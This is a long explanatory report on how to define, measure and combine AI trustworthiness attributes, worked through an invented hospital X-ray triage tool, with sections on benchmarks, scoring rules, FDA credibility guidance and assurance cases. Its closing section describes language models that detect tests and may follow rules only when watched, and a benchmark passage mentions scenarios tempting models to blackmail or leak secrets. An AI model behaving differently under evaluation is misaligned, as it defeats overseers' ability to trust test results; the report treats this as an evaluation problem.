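The best-known definition of accountability in studies of government, from the Dutch scholar Mark Bovens, describes a relation between a person and a forum, such as a court, a regulator or a hospital board. The person has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the person may face consequences. An X-ray tool can't be held accountable in this sense because it can't pay a fine or lose a job. Sifakis treats who can be held accountable for an AI agent's actions as "a distinct institutional question".

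The freeway case includes every part of this relation. Waymo had to answer for its cars to the DMV, which was the forum, and as a consequence it lost permission to carry passengers on California's freeways without a driver. According to Potter, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lifts the restriction. Waymo also has to report crashes to the federal road-safety agency, which can investigate if the reports seem inconsistent.

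The cars contributed evidence, such as the sensor readings Waymo uses to estimate how much a collision changed a vehicle's speed. This evidence provides traceability, the ability to reconstruct from records what a system did and under what conditions. Traceability is the only part of accountability that a system can supply. NIST similarly writes that "accountability presupposes transparency". A forum can't ask useful questions about events that nobody recorded, but keeping records doesn't ensure that a forum exists to examine them.

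Because traceability is easy to measure, suppliers may present it as if it were all of accountability. A tester could pick 100 past scans and check whether the log shows the image, the version of the tool, the output, the time and the radiologist who read the scan. A hospital with complete entries for all 100 would get a perfect score even if nobody ever read the log, or if the person named as responsible were a junior technician with no power to change anything. Counting penalties would be no better, since a year without any could mean either that nothing went wrong or that nobody checked for problems.

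The hospital's safety board could measure accountability better with a drill. It would choose 20 emergencies that the tool missed and ask the named person to explain each one within five days. The board would record how many explanations it got, how many it could check against the log, and whether anything changed afterwards. It should also find out whether patients can bring a complaint themselves, because an organisation can be accountable to one forum without being accountable to everyone. The DMV, for example, restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November, but the order became public only on 17 November.

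Researchers have worked less on accountability than on the other attributes. It was the rarest of the 13 terms Probasco and colleagues searched for, and most of the 50 highly cited papers discussed what it means or why it matters instead of proposing a way to achieve it. Interest was growing, though. None of the 11 major AI conferences they examined mentioned accountability in its call for papers in 2019, but six did in 2023.

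A second hospital with an exact copy of the X-ray tool would get the logging software, but it would still need its own responsible person, board and penalties. Of the four attributes, accountability therefore fits the word "internal" least well. A supplier can truthfully sell the tool as "traceable", but not as "accountable" unless that word also covers promises by the supplier and the hospital.

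### What a system does and how it decides

Most of these checks test what the X-ray tool does, but the question about the drain concerns how it decides. Sifakis bases his account of trustworthy AI agents on this distinction. He argues that the trustworthiness of traditional systems depends on behavioural properties, meaning what the system does, while that of agents also depends on cognitive properties, meaning how an agent uses its knowledge to make decisions. He complains that public and private institutions publish requirements for cognitive properties without methods to check them, and that evaluators often judge these properties mainly by behaviour.

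Two driverless cars might both avoid a closed lane, one because it recognises the cones and warning signs, the other only because its map happens to route it elsewhere that day. A test that records where the cars go would give them the same score, although the car that relies on its map may drive straight into the next closure.

The distinction would still matter if behavioural tests were better. Testers can't try every closure, so some knowledge of how a system decides helps them choose the conditions most likely to expose a fault. For example, they could set up a closure that isn't on the map and see which car stops, but they would think of this test only if they already suspected that a car depends on its map.

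That knowledge is hard to get. A model's written reasoning is one source, but it may leave out shortcuts that the model takes. Engineers can also examine the computation inside a model, or change one feature of the input at a time, as with the erased drain. Changing the input is a behavioural test, but engineers use it to find out what the system's decision depends on. The line between the two kinds of property is therefore less sharp in practice than Sifakis suggests, because much of the evidence about how a system decides comes from what it does under carefully chosen conditions.

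Sifakis also sets a higher standard for agents. He argues that a trustworthy agent must act intentionally and be able to understand the norms that govern its behaviour. An X-ray tool doesn't need to meet this standard. The hospital needs the flag to depend on the lung and not on the drain, and patients are no better off if the tool understands why emergencies matter. The standard makes more sense for a driverless car, because no list of rules covers every gesture a police officer might make. But "understanding" is only useful in a contract once someone defines a test for it, such as whether the car obeys an officer who uses an unfamiliar signal.

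For the X-ray tool, the hospital could combine checks on behaviour, on how the tool decides and on the institution around it:

| Attribute | What testers examine | Pass mark (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Behaviour: the tool's flags on original and altered scans | It misses at most 2% of urgent scans and catches all four versions of at least 95%. |
| Safety | Behaviour in its setting: how long patients wait | At most 1 in 500 patients with a collapsed lung waits more than an hour for a radiologist. |
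| Explainability | How the tool decides: what its flags depend on | Covering the marked region removes at least 90% of flags, and erasing only a drain removes at most 2%. |
| Accountability | The institution: people, records and powers | The named person explains 20 out of 20 missed emergencies within five days, and the board can order the tool off. |

The 93 per cent result in the invented test of altered scans would fail the check in the reliability row, even though the tool misses only 2 per cent of the scans in each version. The hospital would have to repeat the reliability and explainability checks whenever the supplier updates the tool. It would also have to repeat the safety check if a staff shortage lengthens the queue, and the accountability check as soon as the named person leaves.

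## Working out how the attributes relate and combining them into a verdict

The hospital has a pass mark for each attribute, but a tool may reach only some of them. Before the hospital decides whether a strength can make up for a weakness, it needs to know how the attributes affect one another.

### How one attribute bears on another

One attribute can require another, support it, supply evidence for it or conflict with it.

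Accountability requires traceability, because the named person can't explain a missed emergency to the safety board if nobody logged which version of the tool read the scan.

Explainability supports reliability, but reliability doesn't require it. If engineers see from the tool's explanations that it is detecting drainage tubes instead of collapsed lungs, they can retrain it on patients who have no tube. NIST notes that explainable systems are easier to debug and monitor. But the engineers could also have found the fault by counting the collapsed lungs that the tool missed in untreated patients.

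The same marks are also evidence about reliability. When a radiologist sees the tool marking a tube, the hospital has reason to doubt the supplier's test results, even though the tool performs no worse than before. NIST similarly notes that a transparent system may be inaccurate or unfair, but that it is hard to tell whether an opaque one is.

Privacy can conflict with fairness. If the hospital deletes patients' ages from its records so that they can't be stolen, it can no longer count how often the tool misses emergencies in people over 80.

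Confusing these relations can give a supplier undeserved credit. Suppose a supplier argues that its tool's excellent marks make up for missing too many emergencies. The marks improve reliability only by helping engineers find faults or helping the hospital notice them. They can't make up for misses the hospital has already counted.

Manziuk, Barmak and colleagues (2024), in *Representation of Trustworthiness Components in AI Systems*, try to put numbers on such links. They estimate that transparency and explainability overlap by 75 per cent, and that the 11 components they study overlap by about 67 per cent on average. The 75 per cent comes from a definition of transparency with four elements: explainability, interpretability, communication and disclosure. They judge that the first three are directly about passing on information. But they note that disclosure also aims to convey information,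 so another reader could as easily have arrived at 100 per cent. They acknowledge that the method is somewhat subjective. It also compares the wording of definitions, so it can't show whether making a tool more transparent makes it more explainable. The estimate still suggests that a scorecard with separate rows for transparency and explainability may count much the same thing twice.

### Testing NIST's structure

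NIST puts validity and reliability at the base of its diagram of characteristics, because it considers them a necessary condition of trustworthiness. It puts accountability and transparency in a vertical box alongside, because they relate to all the other characteristics.

Reliability is the base in the sense that nobody should rely on a system that doesn't do its job, but the other characteristics don't depend on it. A tool that flagged X-rays at random could still keep every image private, resist every hacker and disclose that its flags are random. NIST itself mentions "inaccurate but secure, privacy-enhanced, and transparent systems" as undesirable, and such systems couldn't exist if privacy needed accuracy. Even safety doesn't strictly need reliability, because a tool that is switched off does no harm.

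Some engineers group the same attributes differently. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on practice in aviation and nuclear power and treats safety as one of four parts of reliability, alongside consistency, robustness and predictability. Either grouping can work in a contract, provided safety has its own pass mark.

The vertical box is easier to defend if it means that the characteristics in it help people assess and improve the others. Logs and published test results help people find out whether a tool is private, secure or fair, and someone who has to answer for faults is more likely to fix them. But a tool can be reliable without any logs, so the other characteristics don't require the ones in the box.

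NIST also writes that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". Yet it asks organisations to balance the characteristics and accepts that some matter more than others in a given situation. This is hard to reconcile with the first claim, because if the weakest characteristic sets the limit, strengthening another doesn't help. The hospital can follow both ideas by first setting a minimum for every characteristic that its use of the tool demands, then making trade-offs only above those minimums. NIST doesn't say how to settle a trade-off, but it asks people to do so openly and be able to justify the result.

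### A conflict that arithmetic forces

Some conflicts would remain however good the technology became. One of them concerns fairness between groups of patients, and it follows from the definitions of four quantities:

- *p*, the base rate, is the share of a group's scans that are urgent.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of urgent scans that the tool misses.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-urgent scans that the tool flags.
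- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged scans that are urgent.

PPV, also called precision, is easily confused with recall, which is the share of emergencies that the tool catches. Mattioli and colleagues, for example, describe a precision close to 1 as a sign that a model missed no true positives, which is what recall measures.

Take a group with *N* scans. The derivation has four steps:

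1. The group has *pN* urgent scans, and the tool catches a share of 1 − FNR of them. The number of correct flags is therefore *pN*(1 − FNR).
2. Correct flags make up a share PPV of all flags, and false flags make up the rest. The number of false flags is therefore the number of correct flags × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
3. The group has (1 − *p*)*N* non-urgent scans, and FPR is the number of false flags divided by this number.
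4. Substituting the first two results into the third cancels *N* and leaves:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose that half of the scans from patients over 80 are urgent, compared with 30 per cent of those from younger adults. In both groups the tool has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2. (These invented figures are far worse than the hospital's specification allows, but they keep the arithmetic simple.)

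| Per 1,000 scans (invented) | Over 80 | Younger adults |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent scans | 500 | 300 |
| Correct flags | 400 | 240 |
| False flags | 100 | 60 |
| Non-urgent scans | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | about 0.086 |

Flagged patients are equally likely to have an emergency in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of emergencies in each. But older patients with nothing urgent are more than twice as likely to be flagged as younger patients with nothing urgent. If engineers raised the younger group's false positive rate to match the older group's 0.20, the younger group would have 140 false flags and its PPV would fall to about 0.63. When base rates differ, no tool that catches some emergencies and raises some false flags can have the same PPV, false negative rate and false positive rate in both groups.

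The hospital therefore has to choose which measures to equalise. A missed emergency can kill, while a false flag takes up a radiologist's time and delays somebody else a little, so the hospital should insist on equal miss rates and accept differences in other measures. A court that used software to predict reoffending would have reason to choose differently, because a false flag could keep someone in prison.

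Other conflicts depend on current methods. NIST mentions that techniques for protecting privacy can make a system less accurate when data are sparse. Several hospitals could reduce that loss by pooling their data. *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from models that read both images and text. Training these models to refuse risky requests often made them less helpful, while training them to reason about the risk before answering made them about as safe and preserved more of their general usefulness. A drafter who meets a trade-off should ask whether anyone has proved it unavoidable or has only observed it in the systems tested so far.

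### Whether explainability costs accuracy

No formula determines whether an explainable system has to be less accurate. NIST says only that organisations might face this trade-off, and Mattioli and colleagues list explainability among the things that may conflict with effectiveness. The usual argument for the trade-off is that a model simple enough for a person to follow, such as a points system with six entries, can't capture everything a large neural network finds in an image.

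The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejects this as a general rule. In 2019 she argued that simple models often predict about as well as opaque ones when the data are meaningful measurements, such as age or blood pressure, and that people can improve a model more easily when they can see how it works.

Each side may be right about a different kind of data. An X-ray is a raw image, not a row of measurements, so a loss of accuracy is more plausible for the hospital's tool than for a credit score. The loss also depends on how the supplier makes the tool explainable. Adding explanatory marks to an existing tool's output doesn't change what it flags, so the miss rate stays the same, though the marks may not reflect how the tool reached its result. Replacing the tool with a simpler one could change the miss rate.

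Even a direct comparison can mislead. Suppose that an opaque tool catches 95 of 100 collapsed lungs in a test and a simpler tool catches 92, so that explainability seems to cost three lungs. But 60 of the patients already had a drainage tube, which the opaque tool had learned to recognise:

| Collapsed lungs caught (invented) | Opaque tool | Simpler tool |
|---|---|---|
| 60 patients with a tube | 60 | 55 |
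| 40 patients without a tube | 35 | 37 |

The simpler tool is better for the untreated patients. Anyone measuring how much performance a system loses by being explainable should therefore check that the test doesn't give higher scores for using a shortcut that an explanation would expose.

### What benchmarks measure, and what they leave out

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tests, can show whether attributes rise together in real systems. Most recent ones concern language models, and many build on a 2024 benchmark called TrustLLM. It names eight dimensions of trustworthiness, including transparency and accountability, according to *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026). But *From Interpretability to Control* (2026) shows that the benchmark scores only six, leaving out those two.

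In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) ran 46 tests on 121 language models and grouped the results into nine scores. Again, none of the scores covers explainability or accountability, so the best evidence on how attributes vary together leaves out half of the Chinese definition.

Deniz and colleagues report correlations between the attributes they measured, on a scale from −1 (one score falls as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (both rise together). Some scores rise together. Models that make up fewer facts also tend to write more secure code (0.73), and models that cope with deliberately altered questions also tend to cope with unusual writing styles (0.75).

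Models that score higher for resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules, tend to score lower for answering harmless requests, with a correlation of −0.39. Deniz and colleagues call this a "safety tax". Claude 3.5 is a clear case, with 99.3 out of 100 for safety alignment and only 67.2 for answering harmless requests. But the pattern is far from universal. It accounts for only about 15 per cent of the variation between models, and GPT-5 scored 90.2 for resisting jailbreaks and 87.9 for answering harmless requests, so the conflict depends on the methods used.

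Privacy was only weakly related to most of the other scores, with an average absolute correlation of 0.13. Deniz and colleagues conclude that standard safety alignment doesn't address privacy. But privacy's correlation with their safety alignment score was 0.38, almost as strong as the safety tax, so "largely separate" would be fairer than "not addressed".

The weak correlations also count against their own framework, in which privacy and fairness form a top layer that builds on safety and security. GPT-4o had the best privacy score (91.1) but resisted jailbreaks badly (51.4), which would be hard to explain if privacy needed the layers below it. Qwen3.5-27B showed the reverse pattern, with the best score for resisting jailbreaks (99.5) and a poor one for privacy (48.4).

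### How far trustworthiness follows capability

A buyer who skips these tests and chooses the most capable model is making a reasonable guess about overall trustworthiness. Across 30 models that read images and text, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.69 between general ability and overall trustworthiness, which accounts for about half of the variation. Ability may not be the cause, because companies that can afford to build very capable models can also afford more safety work. Most of the finer-grained scores were only weakly related to one another.

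Larger models get better overall scores, up to a point. In the Qwen3.5 family, Deniz and colleagues found that the overall score rose from 59.0 to 73.4 as models grew from 0.8 to 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but by only about three more points between 4 and 27 billion. How developers train a model can matter more than its size. When developers trained one 8-billion-parameter model to imitate the answers of a stronger reasoning model, its score for coping with deliberately altered questions fell from 56.9 to 2.6.

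The relation to capability also differs between attributes:

- Larger open models scored higher than smaller ones on three honesty tests in *DeepSight* (2026), for example 0.80 against 0.67 on a test of deception.
- General ability had little connection with a model's tendency to take dangerous actions in *PropensityBench* (2025).
- On a radiology safety benchmark of 34 models, described in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), safety and accuracy came apart, mainly between different ways of setting the models up.
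- In mental health, none of 12 models did well on all eight attributes in *TrustMH-Bench* (2026).

Capability can count against a model's safety. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which people may judge less safe than the much weaker GPT-2 because only GPT-5 could help design a weapon.

Models can become much more accurate without becoming much more reliable. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of tasks, running each task five times. Accuracy rose a good deal over the period, but overall reliability rose only a little. Models got better at judging how likely they were to be right, while their consistency remained low.

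Part of that gap comes from how they measure consistency. If an agent succeeds at a task in a share *s* of its runs, its consistency is (2*s* − 1)². An agent that always fails therefore gets the maximum score of 1, and one that succeeds four times out of five gets 0.36, even though most users would prefer the second. The measure is useful alongside accuracy, but it doesn't measure reliability in NIST's sense of performing as required.

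Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, a study of four safety benchmarks for AI agents, found that small samples are another reason for caution. Among seven models, those that were better at recognising harmless records of agents' actions seemed worse at avoiding harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. Among 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When the researchers drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, positive or negative.

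The second is that a score may not measure its attribute at all. One benchmark asks models to label records as safe or unsafe and reports an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. If a share *b* of the records is unsafe, a program that answers "unsafe" every time scores 2*b*/(1 + *b*). In this benchmark 52.7 per cent of the records are unsafe, so the program would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models.

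Wang and colleagues also compared models' scores on two knowledge tests with their behaviour. Knowledge correlated positively with success at customer-service tasks (0.60) and negatively with good behaviour in fictional scenarios that tempted models to blackmail people or leak secrets (−0.44). The second correlation shrank to −0.16 when the sample grew from 21 to 40 models, so a buyer can't infer much about a model's conduct from its knowledge scores.

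### Four rules for the same two tools

Even good scores for each attribute don't add up to a verdict by themselves. Suppose the supplier offers two versions of the X-ray tool with these invented scores:

| Attribute | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Safety | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Explainability | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Accountability | 0.95 | 0.85 |

The better version depends on the rule for combining the scores:

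| Rule | Version A | Version B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.88 | 0.85 | A |
| Mean with explainability counted twice | 0.824 | 0.85 | B |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.85 | B |
| At least 0.95 for safety and 0.80 for explainability | Fails explainability | Fails safety | Neither |

The first three rules assume that the scores share a scale. Mattioli and colleagues suggest running each scale from 0, where the property is completely absent, to 1, where the system fully satisfies the criterion. This step requires much of the judgement, because equal scores can represent failures of very different severity. A safety score of 0.85 might mean that 15 per cent of patients with a collapsed lung wait too long, which would be a disaster. An explainability score of 0.85 might mean that 15 per cent of flags remain when testers cover the marked region, a weakness the hospital could perhaps accept.

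**The plain mean** assumes that every attribute matters equally and that a gain in one makes up for an equal loss in another. Version A's explainability could fall to 0.48 before its mean dropped to version B's. The mean can also hide large changes. In *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (2026), one method of shrinking a language model raised its fairness score from 44.7 to 54.5 per cent and lowered its ethics, privacy and robustness scores by 5 to 7 points each. The overall score changed by less than 3 points.

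**Weights** let the hospital count some attributes more than others, but it has to be able to defend them. In this example, B wins once explainability has more than about one and a half times the weight of each other attribute. Deniz and colleagues tried six sets of weights for different uses, such as healthcare and writing code. Among their top 15 models, 27 per cent of the pairwise rankings reversed between sets, and GPT-4o moved by as many as 13 places, though broad tiers were fairly stable. Weights therefore matter most when the candidates are close.

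A weighted sum also treats the attributes as independent, as Mattioli and colleagues point out. They suggest using the Choquet integral, a formula that gives weights to combinations of attributes as well as to single ones. With two attributes, it takes the lower score in full, then adds the gap between the scores multiplied by the weight of the higher-scoring attribute on its own. For version A's safety (0.98) and explainability (0.60), the gap is 0.38:

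- If each attribute alone has a weight of 0.5, the result is 0.60 + 0.38 × 0.5 = 0.79, the ordinary mean.
- If each has a weight of 0.3, because neither is worth much without the other, the result is about 0.71.
- If each has a weight of 0.8, because the two largely duplicate each other, the result is about 0.90.

Version B scores 0.85 every time, so version A scores higher only if safety and explainability are near-duplicates, which they aren't. The formula makes such assumptions explicit, but with all four attributes somebody would have to choose 14 weights, and few hospital committees could explain how they arrived at each one.

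**The minimum** assumes that every attribute is essential and that nothing can make up for the weakest. It comes closest to NIST's remark about the weakest characteristics, and it gives a supplier a good reason to improve its worst score. But it ignores the other scores, so a tool with 0.85 on all four attributes would beat one with 0.84 on explainability and 0.99 on the other three, even though a difference of 0.01 may be due to chance.

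If the hospital sets **thresholds**, it treats some failures as unacceptable whatever else the tool does well. The thresholds don't need a common scale, because the hospital can state each one in its own units, such as misses or minutes of waiting. Manziuk and colleagues propose a strict version for AI agents, in which an action must pass a threshold on each of their 11 components.

Thresholds also have drawbacks. A tool just below a threshold fails even if it is much better than the old queue. Adding more checks also makes a good tool more likely to fail one by chance. If it has a 95 per cent chance of passing each of four independent checks, it has only an 81 per cent chance of passing them all.

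Rabanser and colleagues combine two of these rules. They average consistency, predictability and robustness but treat safety as a separate hard constraint. If safety were averaged in, an agent that behaves safely 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1 per cent could still get an excellent overall score.

However, their safety score has a similar weakness. It multiplies the chance of a violation by its average severity, which runs from 0.25 for a minor violation to 1 for a serious one, and subtracts the result from 1. An agent that commits a serious violation in 1 per cent of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a minor violation in 4 per cent. The hospital's separate limit on collapsed lungs left waiting avoids this problem.

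### Scores from a web-ranking formula

In *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025), Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues propose making such assessments less subjective by borrowing PageRank, the formula Google's founders devised for ranking web pages. A page scores highly if other high-scoring pages link to it. Its score is the probability that an imaginary reader is on that page if they follow a random link most of the time (typically 85 per cent) and otherwise jump to a random page. In TrustRank, a later variant, the reader jumps only to "seed" pages that people have chosen as trustworthy.

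Papademas and colleagues replace web pages with the parts of an AI system and aspects of trustworthiness such as accuracy. An arrow from one to another means that the first relies on the second. They then run both formulas on hypothetical systems and read a part's high score as a sign that other parts rely on it to perform well.

The results are still subjective, because they depend heavily on how people draw the arrows and which seeds they pick. In one example, accuracy gets a TrustRank score of 0.185 when the seeds are accuracy and reliability, but 0 when the seeds are reliability and the fallback plan, although nothing about the system has changed. Papademas and colleagues explain that reversing the arrows also changes which items tend to score highly.

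A more serious problem is that the calculation uses no test results. If the X-ray tool began to miss half of all emergencies, its diagram and scores would stay the same. If versions A and B have the same parts connected in the same way, they would get the same scores. The scores in each diagram also add up to 1, so they can show only how a fixed total is divided among the parts, not whether one system deserves more trust than another.

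The method could still help the hospital decide what to test first. If the flags, the marks and the log all rely on the software that loads the images, that software will score highly, and a fault in it would affect all three. Papademas and colleagues suggest monitoring parts with a high PageRank score and a low TrustRank score. They present the method as a complement to other assessments and accept that connections alone can't capture trustworthiness.

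### The hospital's verdict

For a tool that sorts emergencies, the hospital should apply thresholds first. It can fail both versions, because it can keep its present queue while the supplier works on the faults. If several tools pass, the hospital can compare them by a weighted mean or by their separate scores, since there are only four.

The relations between the attributes can help decide which version is worth repairing. Version A's low explainability is a weakness in itself, and it also casts doubt on the 0.99 for reliability, which may come partly from detecting drainage tubes. If A still catches emergencies in patients who never had a tube, the supplier may be able to improve the marks without changing the flags. Version B has to catch more emergencies or catch them sooner, which probably means new training data and repeating every test. A could therefore be the better one to repair,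 even though B wins on two of the four rules.

The hospital should choose its rule and thresholds before it sees any scores, because a manager who already knows the scores can make either version win by picking the right rule.

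## Gathering evidence that the system has the attributes

The hospital has set its thresholds, and the supplier now says that its repaired X-ray tool meets all of them. On the second reading of the Chinese definition, this claim counts only as far as evidence makes it credible. *I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done* (Alglave, 2026) quotes NIST security guidance that also defines trustworthiness in terms of credibility, so that something counts as trustworthy only if "sufficient evidence exists" for the claim that it is. The hospital still has to decide how much evidence is sufficient, which depends on what would happen if the claim were false.

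### Matching the evidence to the risk

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a method for deciding this. The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is draft guidance on AI models that produce information for decisions about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. It isn't binding, and it was still a draft in October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Credibility Framework* (2026), a vendor's guide. The FDA has separate guidance for medical devices such as the X-ray tool, but the method is general enough to borrow. It has seven steps:

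1. State the question that the model helps to answer. For the X-ray tool, this might be "Which scans can wait?"
2. Describe the context of use, including any other evidence that people will use to answer the question.
3. Assess the model risk, which combines the model's influence on the answer with the consequence of a wrong answer.
4. Plan how to establish the model's credibility, in proportion to the risk.
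5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

The FDA illustrates model risk with two imaginary drugs. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so in earlier trials every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants who can go home. The model risk is high because both the model's influence and the consequence of an error are high. The model alone would decide who goes home, and someone wrongly sent home could have the reaction far from treatment.

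Drug B comes in vials, and a model uses images to check whether each vial contains the right amount. A wrong amount could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is high here too. But staff also measure a sample from every batch, which makes the model's influence low and the model risk medium.

The same reasoning gives different answers for different uses of the X-ray tool:

| Use (invented) | Influence | Consequence | Model risk | Evidence the hospital might require |
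|---|---|---|---|---|
| A manager quotes the number of flags, among other figures, in an annual report | Low | Low | Low | The supplier's summary of its own tests |
| The tool can move a scan up the queue, and so can the doctor who ordered it | Low | High | Medium | A test on the hospital's own urgent scans |
| The tool alone decides which scans wait until morning | High | High | High | The same test for each patient group, at several hospitals and after every update |

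The last column is a judgement because the FDA sets no amounts. It says only that high-risk models should meet stricter performance criteria and that companies should describe those criteria in more detail. For some low-risk models, it may ask for very little.

A model's influence can also grow while its documentation stays the same. If doctors stop marking urgent scans because the tool usually does it, the medium-risk use becomes a high-risk one. The FDA partly addresses this by asking companies to test the person and the model together when a person takes part in the decision. The hospital could count how often doctors mark an urgent scan that the tool did not flag.

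In step 4, the FDA wants test data that are independent of the data used to build the model, for example from a different health system. It also wants a confidence interval with every performance estimate. The FDA avoids the word "validation" in its guidance because some developers use it for tuning, in which they compare several trained versions of a model and keep the best. A supplier that "validated" its tool on 5,000 scans may therefore have used those scans to choose the final version, in which case its score on them is probably too high. The hospital should ask whether the supplier used the test scans at any point in development.

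If the evidence falls short in step 7, the company can test more rigorously, add development data or change the modelling approach. It can also add safeguards, use other evidence to reduce the model's influence, or narrow or abandon the proposed use. Some of these changes make the use safer without improving the model. For example, if the hospital also asks doctors to mark urgent scans, fewer emergencies will wait, but the tool will miss as many as before.

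### An assurance case for the X-ray tool

An assurance case is a document that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it, with an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. Without that argument, readers have test results but no explanation of why the results justify relying on the system. Engineers in fields such as rail and nuclear power have long written assurance cases about safety, known as safety cases.

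People often leave out the argument because it seems obvious. "The tool missed none of 149 urgent scans" supports "the tool misses at most 2 per cent of urgent scans" only if the test scans resemble the ones the tool will read later. Writing down this assumption lets a critic ask whether it is true.

The main claim in this invented case is that the tool is trustworthy for sorting adult emergency X-rays at this hospital with its current scanners. The hospital has a threshold for each attribute, so the main claim depends on all four claims below. A full case would add rows for fairness, privacy, security and human control.

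| Claim | Evidence (invented) | Argument | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability: the tool misses at most 2% of urgent scans | It missed none of 149 urgent scans, a random sample from the past year | The scans come from the same kinds of patients and the same scanners as future ones, and the supplier never had them | New scanners, or emergencies that the radiologists missed too |
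| Safety: at most 1 in 500 patients with a collapsed lung waits more than an hour | A timer moves any unread scan to the top of the queue after 40 minutes, and it worked in all 299 trials | A missed flag can't cause a long wait unless the timer fails as well | Too few radiologists at night, or a fault that stops both the tool and the timer |
| Explainability: the marks show what produced the flag | Covering the marked region removed 190 of 200 flags, and erasing only a drain removed none of 149 | The flags depend on the marked region and not on the drain | Another shortcut that nobody tested |
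| Accountability: a named person answers for missed emergencies | In a drill, this person explained 20 out of 20 within five days, and the board practised ordering the tool off | The people responsible have the records and powers they need and can use them | The named person leaves, or the board stops meeting |

The safety row doesn't rely on the tool being good at finding collapsed lungs. The timer's 299 successes support a failure rate below 1 per cent. If the tool missed one collapsed lung in five and the timer failed independently of it, both would fail for at most 1 in 500 patients with a collapsed lung (0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002). The radiologists would still have to read each scan within 20 minutes of the timer moving it.

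The last column matters because the author of an assurance case usually wants it to succeed, and anyone who looks only for supporting evidence will find some. The hospital could ask a radiologist who opposed buying the tool to fill in that column.

### How many urgent scans a test needs

The figure of 149 comes from a short calculation. If the tool misses a share *p* of urgent scans, the chance that it misses none of *n* scans is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence, the test must be long enough that a tool exactly at the limit would have at most a 5 per cent chance of a clean result:

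(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

For a limit of 2 per cent, this is −2.996 / −0.0202, or 148.3, so the test needs 149 urgent scans. A handy approximation is 3 divided by the limit. In the invented hospital, which takes about 500 urgent X-rays a year, the numbers are:

| Miss rate to rule out | Urgent scans needed, with no misses | Time the hospital takes to collect them |
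|---|---|---|
| 5% or more | 59 | 6 weeks |
| 2% or more | 149 | Under 4 months |
| 1% or more | 299 | 7 months |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 | 6 years |

"95 per cent confidence" means that a tool with a miss rate at or above the limit would pass a test like this at most 5 per cent of the time. It doesn't mean that the tool has a 95 per cent chance of being good enough.

Good tools can also fail this test. A tool that misses 1 per cent of urgent scans, half the rate the hospital allows, has only a 22 per cent chance of finishing 149 scans without a miss. A longer test can allow some misses and still support the claim that the miss rate is below 2 per cent. The limit is one miss in 236 urgent scans, two in 313 or 12 in 1,000. With 1,000 scans, the same tool would pass about 79 per cent of the time. The hospital has to fix the number of scans in advance, because a poor tool is more likely to pass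 if the supplier can keep adding scans until the result looks good.

Some commitments are too strict to test this way. To support the limit of 1 in 500 on long waits for patients with a collapsed lung, the hospital would need to see 1,497 such patients with no long waits. If it treats 50 a year, that would take 30 years, so the assurance case relies on the timer.

The calculation makes several assumptions:

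- Each scan is a separate trial. Five scans of the same patient tell the hospital less than one scan each of five patients.
- The test scans are a random sample of the urgent scans that the tool will face in use.
- The tool, the scanners and the patients stay the same afterwards.
- The hospital knows which scans were urgent. If it relies on radiologists' reports, an emergency that both they and the tool missed won't count as a miss.

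A new scanner breaks the assumption that conditions stay the same. Suppose the tool misses 0.5 per cent of urgent scans from the old scanners but would miss 6 per cent from a new model. It has a 47 per cent chance of missing none of 149 urgent scans from the old scanners. If the hospital then replaces half its scanners, the overall miss rate rises to 3.25 per cent, which is above the limit, but the test report will not reflect the change. The hospital needs 149 urgent scans from the new model before it can make the claim for that model. Archived scans can't shorten the wait because they come from the old machines. The same problem affects the limit of 0.1 per cent, since few hospitals keep everything unchanged for six years.

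A new patient group causes a similar problem. If the hospital starts to admit children, a test on adults won't show how many of the children's emergencies the tool misses. Even a group that was in the test may have been too small. If 15 of the 149 scans came from patients over 80 and the tool missed none of them, the hospital can rule out only a miss rate of about 18 per cent or more. With 50 urgent scans a year from that group, the hospital would need three years to collect 149, but six similar hospitals could do it together in six months.

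The FDA therefore asks companies that keep using a model to monitor its performance and plan what will trigger a new test. A change in the share of scans that the X-ray tool flags could be a trigger, in addition to updates and new scanners.

### When a model suspects a test

Some AI systems can behave differently when they are being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed laboratory emissions tests because their software recognised the tests and fully controlled the pollution only during them. The X-ray tool is unlikely to have this problem, but a language model can often detect signs of a test in the wording of a task or in a suspiciously convenient opportunity to misbehave.

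Some models say, while working through a test, that they suspect they are being tested. Such a model may still behave the same way in real use, but good test results can't show whether it always follows the rules or only does so when it thinks someone is checking.

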